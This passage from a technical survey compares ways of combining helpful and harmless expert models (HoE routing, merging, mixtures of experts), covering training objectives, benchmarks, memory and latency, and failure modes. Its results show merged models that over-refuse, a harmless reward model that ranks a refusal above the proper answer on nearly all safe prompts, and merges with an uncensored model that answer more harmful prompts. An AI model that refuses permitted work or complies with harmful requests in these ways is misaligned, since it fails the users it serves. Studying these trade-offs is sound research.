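Suppose HoE has a helpful adapter at (1, 0), a harmless one at (0, 1), a merged one at (0.5, 0.5) and a router at (0.75, 0.25). With two objectives, HoE selects the two adapters or routers whose preferences are closest to the user's. For a user at (0.7, 0.3), these are the router, at a distance of 0.07, and the merged adapter, at 0.28. HoE then finds the mixture of the two that matches the user's preference:

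0.8 × (0.75, 0.25) + 0.2 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.7, 0.3)

The merged adapter gets a weight of 0.2 directly, and the router shares out the other 0.8. For a token in a cooking question, the router might give 60% of its share to the helpful adapter and 40% to the merged one, so their final weights would be 0.48 and 0.52. For the office-password question, it might give them 10% and 90%, which would make the weights 0.08 and 0.92. If W is the frozen weight matrix and wⱼ the final weight of adapter j, the layer outputs

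y = Wx + Σⱼ wⱼBⱼAⱼx

At this preference, the harmless adapter has no weight of its own, no matter how dangerous the request is, so harmlessness training affects the answer only through the merged adapter.

The two nearest experts sometimes both lie on the same side of the user's preference. For a user at (0.4, 0.6), the two nearest are again the merged adapter and the router, and both favour helpfulness more than the user does. No mixture of them with positive weights gives (0.4, 0.6), so HoE would have to use the more distant harmless adapter.

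Li and colleagues show how the mixture of adapters can change within an answer. In their example, helpfulness, harmlessness and humour have roughly equal weights, and a user asks what to say to a friend whose heavy makeup makes her look like a clown. The helpful adapter has the most influence on the opening words, "Maybe you could say something like". The harmless and humorous adapters gain influence as the model suggests saying "I think you look beautiful without makeup."

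### Training for the worst-served objective

Li and colleagues train each router with PPO. The obvious reward to use is the sum of all the rewards, weighted by the router's preference, but this can push the model to one end of the frontier. Suppose a router could reach only three settings, and the two objectives count equally:

| Setting | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum | Largest weighted shortfall from 10 |
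|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Training on the weighted sum would never choose the compromise, C. Changing the weights doesn't help, because any change raises the score of either A or B above 5 and leaves C at 4.

Tchebycheff scalarisation instead sets a target zᵢ for each reward Rᵢ and trains the model to minimise the largest weighted shortfall:

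maxᵢ λᵢ(zᵢ − Rᵢ)

With a target of 10 for both rewards, C is now the best setting. If the router could move smoothly between settings, a preference of (0.7, 0.3) would produce a model that fell short of the target by 3 points on helpfulness for every 7 on harmlessness.

A model that could write any mixture of answers could choose at random between A's and B's, averaging 5 on both objectives, which beats C. The weighted sum therefore misses compromises like C only because a small router over frozen adapters can't produce every mixture.

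The objective with the largest shortfall can change abruptly during training, which makes reinforcement learning unstable. Li and colleagues use a smoother version that gives each objective a training weight proportional to

exp(λᵢ(zᵢ − Rᵢ))

At setting A, harmlessness would get over 99% of the training weight, and at C each objective half. In the researchers' tests, training on the weighted sum often drifted towards the ends of the frontier and became unstable, while the Tchebycheff version stayed stable and covered the whole frontier.

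Lu and Jiang (2026) had more mixed results in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. They trained small models to solve maths problems accurately, briefly and clearly, and compared nine ways of combining the rewards. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the weighted sum sacrificed an objective. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smooth Tchebycheff method also lost accuracy during training. It finished at about 44% accuracy, compared with about 36% for the weighted sum, but its answers were several times as long as those from the paper's own method.

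HoE trains its routers with PPO, which contradicts its abstract's claim that the method "eliminates the need for model training". In the 2026 version, "training-free" means that no full model needs retraining for each new objective. This saves training if suitable experts already exist, but each router still needs its own reinforcement learning run and a reward model for every objective.

### Results against other methods

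The 2025 version reports tests on 14 objectives and 200 preference settings, with 15 baselines. (The 2026 abstract counts 16 objectives.) Most of the experiments used Llama 2 7B. In all seven pairs of objectives tested, HoE's frontier was better than those of rewarded soups and MOD. It also came close to weighted-reward training, although Li and colleagues could train those models at only a few preferences.

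The closest competitor on these pairs was Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which uses a single model with no experts. According to *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026), the developer fine-tunes the model on answers with their reward scores written into the prompt. A user can then ask for an answer with particular scores, such as high helpfulness and moderate humour. The developer has to know the range of each reward and find a way to turn preference weights into target scores. Adding an objective requires retraining the model.

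HoE beat RiC on five of the seven pairs. RiC did slightly better at some settings, including some that traded helpfulness against harmlessness. Li and colleagues suggest that RiC handles strong conflicts better because part of its training is online, using new answers the model generates.

The researchers also compared four methods on HelpSteer, a dataset with five objectives: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The table shows average scores at equal weights. It also shows complexity and verbosity scores, both at equal weights and when each counted three times as much as the other objectives.

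| Method | Average, equal weights | Complexity, equal | Complexity, triple | Verbosity, equal | Verbosity, triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 58.24 | 37.3 | 40.5 | 41.9 | 44.3 |
| MOD | 60.00 | 40.0 | 42.9 | 45.9 | 48.1 |
| RiC | 61.08 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 43.8 | 49.9 |
| HoE | 62.10 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 47.5 | 49.3 |

HoE had the highest average at equal weights, although RiC scored higher on helpfulness and coherence. But HoE responded least to the change in preferences, and RiC overtook it on the two objectives that now mattered most. Li and colleagues report that HoE leads RiC by 2.5 points at the new setting, using a plain average. Weighting the scores by the user's preferences cuts that lead to 1.1 points.

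*MATO* (2026) also found that RiC was easy to steer. When the researchers varied the weights on helpfulness and humour, RiC and MOD gave smooth frontiers, but they generally scored lower overall than methods that needed no training.

Lee and colleagues' own single-model method writes the preference weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". It trains the model with reinforcement learning, focusing on the preferences where the model currently does worst. This applies the idea behind Tchebycheff scalarisation to preferences instead of objectives. The method produced the best frontier on most tasks and matched or beat methods that keep several models.

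### The weakest pair

HoE's main test with three objectives used Llama 3.1 8B and two sets of prompts that none of the methods had trained on. HoE came first in 11 of 14 comparisons. PAD, which adjusts a model's predictions as it generates text, won the other three. But six of the comparisons measured a single objective, for which HoE mainly needs a good adapter. HoE won five of the eight that combined objectives.

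The table shows results on HelpSteer2 prompts for combinations of objectives, including versions of HoE with different numbers of experts. The first three adapters each cover one objective, and the fourth is an equal merge. Li and colleagues used the version with four adapters and one router to compare HoE with other methods.

| Method | Helpful and harmless | Harmless and humorous | Humorous and helpful | All three |
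|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Rewarded soup | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| PAD | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| HoE, 3 adapters and 1 router | 0.64 | 1.26 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| HoE, 4 adapters | 0.65 | 1.48 | 1.56 | 1.04 |
| HoE, 4 adapters and 1 router | 0.66 | 1.58 | 1.63 | 1.01 |
| HoE, 4 adapters and 3 routers | 0.69 | 1.64 | 1.71 | 1.12 |

On helpfulness and harmlessness together, PAD scored 0.95 to HoE's 0.66, though Li and colleagues describe PAD's wins as slight. All seven other alignment methods in this test beat HoE on that pair, and HoE barely improved on the base model. Extra adapters and routers helped with the other combinations but made almost no difference to this one.

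The comparison may also be unfair to rewarded soups. On the other set of prompts, the 2025 version reports scores for helpfulness alone of 0.88 for the soup and 3.05 for HoE. A soup that puts all its weight on the helpful expert is the same as that expert, and Li and colleagues say that the two methods combined the same models, so HoE's compressed copy should have scored about the same as the soup. The 2026 version omits the soup's single-objective scores but leaves the other scores unchanged.

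HoE did better in another test that set helpfulness against safety, using OR-Bench's over-refusal prompts. It distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones better than LoRAMoE, which trains its adapters and router together. Li and colleagues credit HoE's router, which was trained specifically to balance those two objectives, whereas LoRAMoE's weighted four tasks equally.

### How many experts and what rank

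In tests with two objectives, adding one router to the two single-objective adapters brought a modest improvement. Adding one merged adapter instead improved the frontier a lot near that adapter's own preference but less elsewhere. Adding both a router and a merged adapter covered nearly the whole frontier. Adding two merged adapters did better still, though the second helped less than the first. With five objectives, going from one router to three raised the equal-weight average from 62.1 to 62.9, and going to five did not raise it further.

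The best rank depended on the objective. In the 2025 version, a rank of 128 was enough for assistant objectives such as helpfulness and humour, but maths scores dropped noticeably at lower ranks. In the 2026 version, higher ranks consistently did better, and the recommended rank is 256, as a balance between performance and efficiency.

Li and colleagues acknowledge two main limits. HoE depends on existing single-objective models, which may not be available and can take a long time to train. It also depends on merging and compression, which may not work for every objective.

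### A later test

In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) compared HoE with rewarded soups, MOD and RiC on Llama 2 7B. When helpfulness competed with safety, HoE, MOD and rewarded soups all lay on about the same curve between the two experts. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that HoE beat MOD and rewarded soups on every pair of objectives.

Kong and colleagues ran HoE only once, as a baseline for their own method. They describe its routers as learning from a weighted sum of rewards, not from the Tchebycheff objective. If they trained the routers that way, they left out the part of HoE meant to keep it away from the ends of the frontier.

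Results from their own method suggest that routing could still improve on a fixed merge. The method creates many candidate routers, keeps those that extend the frontier most, and varies them to produce the next set. Its frontier extended well beyond HoE's on the same task.

Kong and colleagues also estimated how much a system could gain by choosing the best merge coefficients for each prompt. When the user's preferences weighted helpfulness and safety equally, using those weights as the coefficients scored 0.58, while choosing the best coefficients for each prompt scored 0.65. A real router might gain less, because the researchers chose the coefficients after seeing how each answer scored.

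## Memory, latency and training cost compared

A developer choosing between merging, routing and output mixing also has to consider the resources needed to train, store and run each design. Three experts made from Llama 2 7B are a convenient example, since H3Fusion, TrinityX and HoE all used this model. At 16 bits, each weight takes two bytes.

### How many weights each design stores

Each of the model's 32 layers has a feed-forward network with three matrices of 4,096 by 11,008. Together these networks hold

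32 × 3 × 4,096 × 11,008 ≈ 4.33 billion weights

The attention matrices hold another 2.15 billion weights, and the tables that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers hold 0.26 billion. That makes 2.41 billion outside the feed-forward networks and 6.74 billion in total.

A rank-128 adapter has 1.05 million parameters for each 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and 1.93 million for each feed-forward matrix. Adapting every matrix in all 32 layers takes 320 million parameters per expert.

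| Design | Weights (billions) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Merged model | 2.41 + 4.33 = 6.74 | 13.5 |
| One base model with three adapters | 6.74 + 3 × 0.32 = 7.70 | 15.4 |
| Mixture of experts (MoE) | 2.41 + 3 × 4.33 = 15.4 | 30.8 |
| Three full models | 3 × 6.74 = 20.2 | 40.4 |

The MoE row assumes that the experts share their attention weights, as in H3Fusion. The adapters need half as much memory as the MoE.

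An MoE's memory use grows linearly with the number of experts. Song and Zheng write that this makes a system with K experts K times as expensive to deploy as a merged model, but that multiple is right only if every expert is a full model. When the experts share attention, three take 2.3 times the memory of a merged model and eight take 5.5 times. Eight experts built as adapters take only 1.4 times as much memory as a merged model.

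Some designs need more memory than three full models. One is Branch-Train-Stitch, which Chamma and colleagues include in their software. It keeps every expert intact alongside a copy of the base model and trains small layers that pass information between them. With three experts, it needs four full models, which take up 53.9 GB without the connecting layers. Chamma and colleagues acknowledge that fitting all the models in memory can be a problem.

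### Latency for one user

A GPU has to read each weight from its main memory before multiplying by it. When generating text for one user, it uses each two-byte weight for one multiplication and one addition per token, or one operation per byte. According to *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025), GPUs can perform roughly 100 to 200 operations in the time they take to read a byte. A GPU serving one user therefore spends nearly all its time reading weights.

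The time per token is then roughly the bytes read divided by the memory bandwidth. If a GPU reads 2,000 GB per second, the merged model takes 6.7 milliseconds per token, the base model with three adapters takes 7.7, and three full models run in turn take 20.2. The MoE stores 15.4 billion weights, but with top-2 routing it reads only 11.1 billion (2.41 + 2 × 4.33) for each token. That takes 11.1 milliseconds, 1.64 times as long as the merged model.

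Li and colleagues measured inference time for Llama 2 7B aligned to three objectives. Multi-objective decoding (MOD) took 3.10 times as long as a merged model, close to the predicted 3.0. HoE took 1.23 ± 0.2 times as long as the merged model, compared with a prediction of 1.14 for three adapters. They extrapolate that HoE could handle at least 12 objectives before its inference time doubled.

The estimate was less accurate for H3Fusion, which took 2.4 times as long as its base model rather than the predicted 1.64 times, probably because its software ran the experts one after another.

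*Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) tested a similar estimate. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass, which usually uses more experts than an ordinary pass. Counting bytes overstated the resulting slowdown. The estimated ratio of ordinary-pass time to checking-pass time was too low by 0.06 for Mixtral and by 0.37 for Qwen3-235B, which has much smaller experts. Mixtral's experts are about as large as those in the Llama example, so the estimate should be reasonably good for Llama.

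If the experts are adapters on one base model, mixing the outputs of three experts can take less than three times as long as running one. The system can send three copies of each token through the base model in one batch, reading the base weights only once. Li and colleagues accept that MOD could share a base model this way, but object that it could then no longer combine models with different architectures. Their cost table lists only 7.48 billion stored parameters for MOD, so they may have used adapters and run the three passes separately.

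### Serving many users at once

Companies usually generate text for many users in a batch. The GPU reads each weight once and uses it for every user who needs it. With 16 users, the GPU still reads 13.5 GB at each step for the merged model, or about 0.8 GB per user.

An MoE benefits less because different tokens need different experts. If a layer has n experts and uses k for each token, the number that a batch of b tokens will use is, on average,

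n × (1 − (1 − k/n)ᵇ)

according to *Inference economics of language models* (2025). With three experts and top-2 routing, two tokens use 2.67 experts on average and four tokens use 2.96. From about four users upwards, the MoE therefore reads almost all of its 30.8 GB at every step, 2.3 times as much as the merged model. The formula assumes that tokens choose their experts independently and that every expert is equally popular. A batch of similar prompts would probably use fewer.

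Models with many experts reach this point later. *XShare* (2026) reports that batches of 32 tokens used 62% of all experts and batches of 64 used 95%. *BASE* (2026) measured the effect on speed by limiting how many experts each layer could use for a batch of 16. The time per token rose almost linearly with the limit on all three models tested.

With very large batches, computation becomes the bottleneck instead of memory. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* puts the batch size at which this happens in the thousands for MoE models with many experts. The threshold is the 100 to 200 operations per byte multiplied by n/k, where n is the number of experts and k is the number each token uses, so a model that uses two of three experts would need only about 150 to 300 tokens. Beyond that, the MoE's running time falls back to about 1.64 times the merged model's, because each token still passes through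 11.1 billion weights.

Software can affect generation speed as much as a model's design does. *MoRE* (2026) describes an MoE design with many experts. Generation at first slowed sharply as experts were added, because the software looped over nearly the whole list of experts to find the few it needed. In the final results, MoRE models had 6 to 12 times as many experts as the ordinary MoE models they were matched with, but their generation times were within 3% of those models' times at every batch size from 4 to 256.

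A merged model has one set of preference weights, so users in the same batch who want different balances need different models. If 16 users choose five different settings, the GPU has to store and read five merged models, which take up 67.4 GB in total. With adapters, all 16 users can share the base weights while the system mixes the adapters differently for each user.

### Attention caches

The GPU also has to store and read a cache for each user. To avoid recalculating earlier tokens, every attention layer keeps two lists of 4,096 numbers for each token so far. In Llama 2 7B this comes to

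32 layers × 2 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.52 MB per token

A conversation of 4,096 tokens, the longest the model accepts, takes up 2.1 GB.

A merged model, an MoE with shared attention and a base model with adapters each need one cache per user. Output mixing needs one per expert for each user, since each expert processes the conversation differently. With three experts, output mixing uses 6.4 GB for one long conversation and 103 GB for sixteen, while the other designs use 34 GB for sixteen.

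The table shows the total memory for 16 such conversations and the estimated time per step relative to a merged model. The time estimates assume that reading memory is the only bottleneck.

| Design | Memory, 16 long conversations (GB) | Time, one user | Time, 16 short conversations | Time, 16 long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged model | 47.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Base with three adapters | 49.8 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.04 |
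| MoE, top-2 | 65.2 | 1.64 | 2.28 | 1.36 |
| Three full models | 143.5 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

As conversations get longer, the caches make up more of the total, so the extra weights in an MoE or a set of adapters matter less. This doesn't help output mixing, which multiplies the caches by the same factor as the weights. On an 80 GB GPU, every design except three full models could handle all 16 conversations. Sharing one base model between the experts would still leave output mixing needing about 118 GB.

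### Models to train, store and run

Li and colleagues compare methods by the number of models each stores, trains and runs. In the table, N is the number of objectives and M is the number of preference settings. M is usually much larger than N.

| Method | Models stored | Models trained | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-reward training | M | M | 1 |
| Rewarded soup | N | 0 | 1 |
| Rewards-in-Context (RiC) | More than 1 | More than 1 | 1 |
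| MOD | N | 0 | N |
| GenARM | 0 | 0 | More than N |
| PARM | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| PAD | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| LoRAMoE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HoE | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The table's zeros can understate training cost. Rewarded soups and MOD need no training only if the experts already exist, and otherwise need N training runs. The table omits GenARM's reward models from both storage and training. HoE's zero omits its routers, which have about 8 million trained parameters in the three-objective test, still far fewer than RiC's 640 million.

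The inference column is also a rough guide, because it counts a pass through a small reward model the same as one through the main model, although the small model may have far fewer weights to read.

Adding an objective or changing how the experts are combined can require more training. For their comparison, Li and colleagues trained nine new RiC models for each pair or trio of objectives. A soup, MOD or HoE can reuse the existing experts.

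Distillation moves the extra computation of output mixing from inference to training. Lotfi and colleagues first learned the best fixed weights for mixing the outputs of ten adapters, which meant running all ten at every training step. They then trained a single adapter to imitate the mixture. This adapter needed only one pass per token and did slightly better than an equal mixture of outputs, but the two stages took about twice as much optimisation as learning the mixing weights alone.

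A developer with a large library of experts can also reduce their number before combining them. The ten adapters that Lotfi and colleagues used were derived from a library of 256, one for each task. The library's creators grouped the tasks by the similarity of their adapters' weights, then trained one new adapter for each group. This cuts storage by about 96%, but it requires ten more training runs and the original training data, which the developer may not have for experts trained by others.

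### Finding the coefficients and merging

Merging takes no training, but finding good coefficients requires generating and scoring answers. Testing all 66 coefficient settings for three experts, in steps of 0.1, on 1,000 prompts each would take 66,000 answers, about as many as Karouzos and Aletras generated to train both adapters of a two-objective soup. Training needs additional compute to update the weights, but the search still takes a substantial amount.

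Developers can use a guided search to test fewer settings. For two of their merging baselines, Li and colleagues used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples settings, keeps the best and concentrates the next samples around them.

The merge itself is usually quick. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (Maurya, Lin and colleagues, 2026) timed several methods on 20 image classifiers with about 86 million parameters each.

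| Method | Merge time (s) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 14.6 | 64.2 |
| Iso-C | 17.1 | 75.8 |
| TIES | 39.6 | 66.3 |
| RegMean | 84.1 | 75.5 |
| TSVM | 153.3 | 78.3 |
| Sequential alignment | 176.0 | 82.1 |

Iso-C and TSVM both use singular value decomposition and need no data, but TSVM took nine times as long as Iso-C. RegMean runs sample inputs through each expert and chooses merged weights that keep each layer's outputs close to the experts'. Sequential alignment, the study's proposed method, merges the model part by part, running sample inputs through the parts already merged so that later layers can correct earlier errors. Raising the number of sample images per task from 128 to 2,048 increased sequential alignment's merge time from about two minutes to more than ten, but added only 1.6 points of accuracy.

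Three Llama 2 7B experts have about 12 times as many weights in total as the 20 image classifiers. If merging time grows in proportion to the number of weights, task arithmetic would take about three minutes, which agrees with the three to four minutes MergeAlign took to combine two 8-billion-parameter models. Singular value decomposition would slow down more, because its running time grows faster than the number of weights in a matrix.

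More elaborate methods can take far longer. *CrossMean* (Eliasof, 2026) presents a method that compares the inputs each layer receives in the merged model with those it received in the original expert. On the largest image model tested, with 632 million parameters, the method took 69 times as long as RegMean and raised accuracy from 88.9% to 90.2%. On a smaller one, it took 31 times as long and raised accuracy from 76.7% to 81.4%. It used about a third less memory than RegMean in both cases.

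The extra time may be worthwhile for language models too. Maurya and colleagues merged three Llama 2 7B adapters, one each for maths, code and following instructions. A version of sequential alignment averaged 48.2 on three benchmarks, compared with 39.2 for task arithmetic and 34.5 for TIES. The developer does the merge only once, and the merged model then runs as fast as any other model of its size.

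That holds only if the merged model keeps the original architecture. Maurya and colleagues also tried widening the attention layers to hold more of what each expert had learned. Quadrupling the layers' inner dimension raised accuracy on the image classifiers from 82.4% to 83.7%, but cut speed from 3,261 to 1,999 images per second. This slowdown recurs every time the model runs, whereas a slow merge happens only once.

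### Matching the design to the need

When the balance between objectives is fixed, a merged model takes the least memory and compute to run, at 13.5 GB and one forward pass per token. A single model trained on mixed data takes the same, so the choice between them depends on quality and how much training each needs. Merging makes most sense when the expert models already exist.

A developer with a few user profiles, such as a cautious assistant for schools and a franker one for security researchers, can keep one merged model for each. Three merged models take up 40.4 GB, as much as the three original experts, and ten take up 135 GB. Compressing each merged model into a rank-128 adapter, as HoE does, would reduce the total for ten to about 20 GB. But compression may lower quality, since HoE's merged adapter did worse than an uncompressed TIES merge.

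Adapters suit continuous adjustment best when many people use the system at once, since each user can have a different mixture without a separate model. For a single user, merging the experts again after every change is also practical. If the three experts are already in GPU memory, a linear merge reads 40.4 GB and writes 13.5 GB. At 2,000 GB per second, this takes about 27 milliseconds, as long as generating four tokens. Methods such as TSVM and RegMean are too slow to rerun after every change.

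Output mixing also allows continuous adjustment, but its extra forward passes and caches are hard to justify when the experts share a base model and an adapter mixture works equally well. It is more useful for combining models of different sizes or architectures.

An MoE such as H3Fusion adjusts to the prompt instead of the user. It suits a developer who wants one policy but expects some prompts to need mostly the helpful expert and others mostly the harmless one. Adapters with a router can do this too, in half the memory, so full-size experts are worth using only if compressing them into adapters loses too much quality.

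## What goes wrong when objectives conflict

Combining experts can fail in four ways. One objective can dominate a merge, or an unsafe model can make the merged model unsafe. In a mixture of experts, the router can send inputs to the wrong experts. In systems that keep each expert's answer separate, the answers can contradict each other. Nearly all the evidence comes from models with 12 billion parameters or fewer.

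### One objective takes over

In *Sequential Preference Optimization*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested merging on objectives they had deliberately made to conflict. They started with pairs of answers that people had ranked separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then added refusals, which are completely harmless but give no help. They trained one reward model for each objective and averaged the two models' weights equally. The table shows how often each model gave the better answer the higher score.

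| Reward model | Helpfulness (%) | Harmlessness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 67.1 | 37.1 |
| Harmless | 35.4 | 71.0 |
| Merged | 51.2 | 48.2 |

Guessing would score 50%, so the merged model had learned almost nothing useful about either objective. Rewarded soups rely on the hypothesis that a merge scores at least as well as the average of its experts. This merge matched the average for helpfulness but fell about 6 points short of it for harmlessness.

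Lou and colleagues then merged two language models, each trained with DPO on a different objective. GPT-4 compared the merged model's answers with those of SPO, their own method, which trains a single model on one objective after another and penalises it for losing what it learned earlier. The table gives SPO's win rate, so a lower figure means its opponent did better.

| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts (%) | Harmlessness prompts (%) |
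|---|---|---|
| Helpful expert | 47.7 | 65.8 |
| Harmless expert | 68.6 | 46.3 |
| Merged model | 79.0 | 41.2 |

The merged model behaved like a more extreme version of the harmless expert, losing to SPO on helpfulness even more often than that expert did. Lou and colleagues suggest that harmless answers prevail because they follow simpler patterns, such as refusals. That may be true, but the researchers had added the refusals to the data themselves.

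One objective can also dominate the merged model when the experts' weight changes hardly oppose each other. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained two safety experts from a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. One graded the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, and the other refused harmful requests written to get past a model's safeguards. They merged the two experts with equal weights, using four rules.

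| Model | Correct grades (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 28.7 |
| Grading expert | 77.0 | 0.8 |
| Refusal expert | 0.8 | 88.0 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 | 81.1 |
| Spherical interpolation | 12.9 | 81.2 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 |

The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, but the refusal expert's was four to five times as long in every layer. When one of two perpendicular vectors is four times as long as the other, their average points almost entirely along the longer one (its cosine with the longer vector is 0.97, and with the shorter 0.24). TIES makes this worse because it resolves sign conflicts in favor of the larger value, which was the refusal expert's in 73.5% of conflicts.

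The refusal expert had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading expert on about 9,000. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal expert on 9,000 examples, grading still failed under three of the four merging rules, with at most 10.5% of grades correct. The fourth rule, DARE with TIES, now favoured grading, with 20.0% correct grades but only 29.2% refusals. The difference in training set size therefore explains part of the problem but probably not all of it.

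Another likely cause is dilution, because every merge halved the grading expert's already small changes. Random guesses among four grades would be right about a quarter of the time, so a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving grades in the required form. A larger coefficient might have preserved the expert's effect, but the researchers tested only equal weights.

### An unsafe model in the merge

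Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) showed in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that merging aligned models with a misaligned one can make the result unsafe. Their remedy, as Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *When Skills Meet Safety*, uses synthetic safety data to optimise each merge. A developer therefore has to repeat the work for every new combination. Ma and colleagues found that two well-aligned base models answered more harmful prompts when an uncensored model made up a larger share of the merge, under every merging rule they tested.

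The rule's small effect is unsurprising because TIES and DARE select changes by size, by sign or at random, and none of these indicates whether a change makes a model more dangerous.

A model can make a merge less safe without having been trained to behave badly. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merges instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their own base models. Scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, got worse as the base model's share grew, then levelled off near the base model's own score. The paper argues that this adds no new risk, since anyone can already download the base model. That reasonably answers worries about misuse, but it doesn't help a developer who wants the merged model to be a safe assistant.

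However, one unsafe model doesn't always make the merged model unsafe. When Thakkar and colleagues merged unsafe medical and financial experts with a well-aligned model, the merged models were about as safe as the aligned one.

Song and Zheng consider merging models for medical use an open problem because the merged model has to be safe, remain accurate, and express the right amount of uncertainty.

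### The router chooses badly

Suppose someone asks, "How many paracetamol tablets are too many for a six-year-old?" The person may be a parent whose child has just got hold of the packet, or someone who intends harm. In either case, a good answer tells them to contact emergency services or a poison helpline immediately. But a router that picks only one expert has to treat the question as either a request for help or a threat.

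The table gives made-up router scores for two wordings of the question.

| Wording | Helpful score | Harmless score | Softmax weights | Top-1 choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "…are too many for a six-year-old?" | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.51 and 0.49 | Helpful |
| "…are dangerous for a six-year-old?" | 1.02 | 1.05 | 0.49 and 0.51 | Harmless |

If the system mixed both experts according to their softmax weights, the rewording would change the mixture by only 2 percentage points. With top-1 routing, the same rewording replaces one expert with the other. A real router picks an expert for every token in every layer, so one switch may not matter much, but a new wording can cause many switches at once.

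Ordinary routers are sensitive to small changes in their input. In *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), adding slight random noise to a router's input changed which experts it chose. The overlap between the old and new sets averaged 0.650, where 1 means the sets are identical. Two sets of eight experts that share six would score 0.6.

However, routing may change very little when the right response changes. *RARE* (2026) compares routing in three mixture-of-experts models when they refuse a harmful question and when they comply with it. The models used more similar experts when refusing and answering the same question than when refusing two different questions. Routing followed the topic much more than the intent or the response. On this evidence, the worried parent and the person who intends harm would probably get nearly the same experts.

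Nobody had assigned objectives to the experts in those models. A gating loss could teach a router to separate dangerous prompts from others, but only if the training labels make that distinction. A router trained on labels based on the source dataset, like H3Fusion's, might learn to recognise medical questions without learning which ones are dangerous.

Another routing problem arises when a developer merges two models that are already mixtures of experts. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Merging Breaks Routing*, call it routing breakdown. Averaging two routers' weights averages their scores, and the result can be a choice that neither router would have made:

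| Router | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Top-1 choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths model | 3 | 0 | 2 | A |
| Code model | 0 | 3 | 2 | B |
| Merged model | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | C |

Huang and colleagues merged maths and code versions of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion process each token. The merged router's choice of experts differed from the original model's in 50.11% of cases, or in about eight of the 16 layers per token, and 99.98% of tokens had at least one changed choice. Giving the merged router to an original model made it worse. Restoring the original router to the merged model recovered much of the performance lost in merging.

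Their remedy leaves the experts alone and adjusts only the router. For each layer, it looks for router weights W that minimise

Σᵢ KL(rᵢ(x) ‖ softmax(Wx))

averaged over sample inputs x from each task, where rᵢ(x) is the set of probabilities that the router of original model i gives to the experts. Solving an approximate version of this problem takes no further training.

The adjustment gave modest gains, raising the average score by 0.17 to 0.88 points across six merging rules. With the best rule, the score rose from 38.08 to 38.96, compared with 40.05 for the separate models on their own tasks. Before the adjustment, half the routing choices had changed but the score had fallen by only 2 points, so many of the experts must be fairly interchangeable. Experts might not be interchangeable if one had learned to refuse and another to comply.

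Routing breakdown matters to developers who merge existing mixture-of-experts models, as the Occamy-1.0 team did. It doesn't affect systems like H3Fusion, whose developers train a new router after assembling the experts.

### The answers contradict each other

When experts would give opposite answers, a system that combines them may switch between the answers, as in the "Sure" and "Sorry" example. It may also lose the difference between them, as in the merge of think and no-think experts. It can also put both answers into one response, as H3Fusion did when asked about living secretly in someone's house.

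There is less direct evidence for this problem than for the other three. Kashyap and colleagues, who had earlier described separate representations as part of axis collapse, studied a model that processes each prompt along three pathways, one per objective. When they adjusted the pathways independently, the internal representations formed separate clusters. This shows that the pathways differed, but not that they gave contradictory answers, since a helpful answer and an honest one can have different representations and still agree.

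### Is the method or the objective at fault?

The conflict seems to arise even when one model is trained on both objectives, without any merging. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families on Anthropic's preference data, some for helpfulness, some for harmlessness and some for both. The models trained for both did not consistently match the specialists.

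The table gives average accuracy on some of the helpfulness tests. In the adversarial tests, the worse answer looks attractive but doesn't do what the user asked.

| Test | Helpful model (%) | Harmless model (%) | Trained on both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, easy | 87.39 | 17.83 | 88.44 |
| LLMBar, natural | 61.39 | 44.44 | 57.17 |
| LLMBar, adversarial (GPTInst) | 22.77 | 64.67 | 22.34 |
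| LLMBar, adversarial (Neighbor) | 23.47 | 74.25 | 21.35 |

The harmless model did far better on the adversarial tests, even though they measure helpfulness. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a model harder to deceive. The scores are also consistent with the harmless model picking whichever answer the helpful model rejected, since the two specialists' accuracies add up to roughly 100% in each row. Picking answers this way would raise its accuracy when the attractive answer is wrong, but lower it sharply on ordinary questions.

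The harmless model was also poor at distinguishing prompts that required caution from those that didn't. On one set of safe prompts, it scored the proper answer above a refusal only 5.76% of the time.

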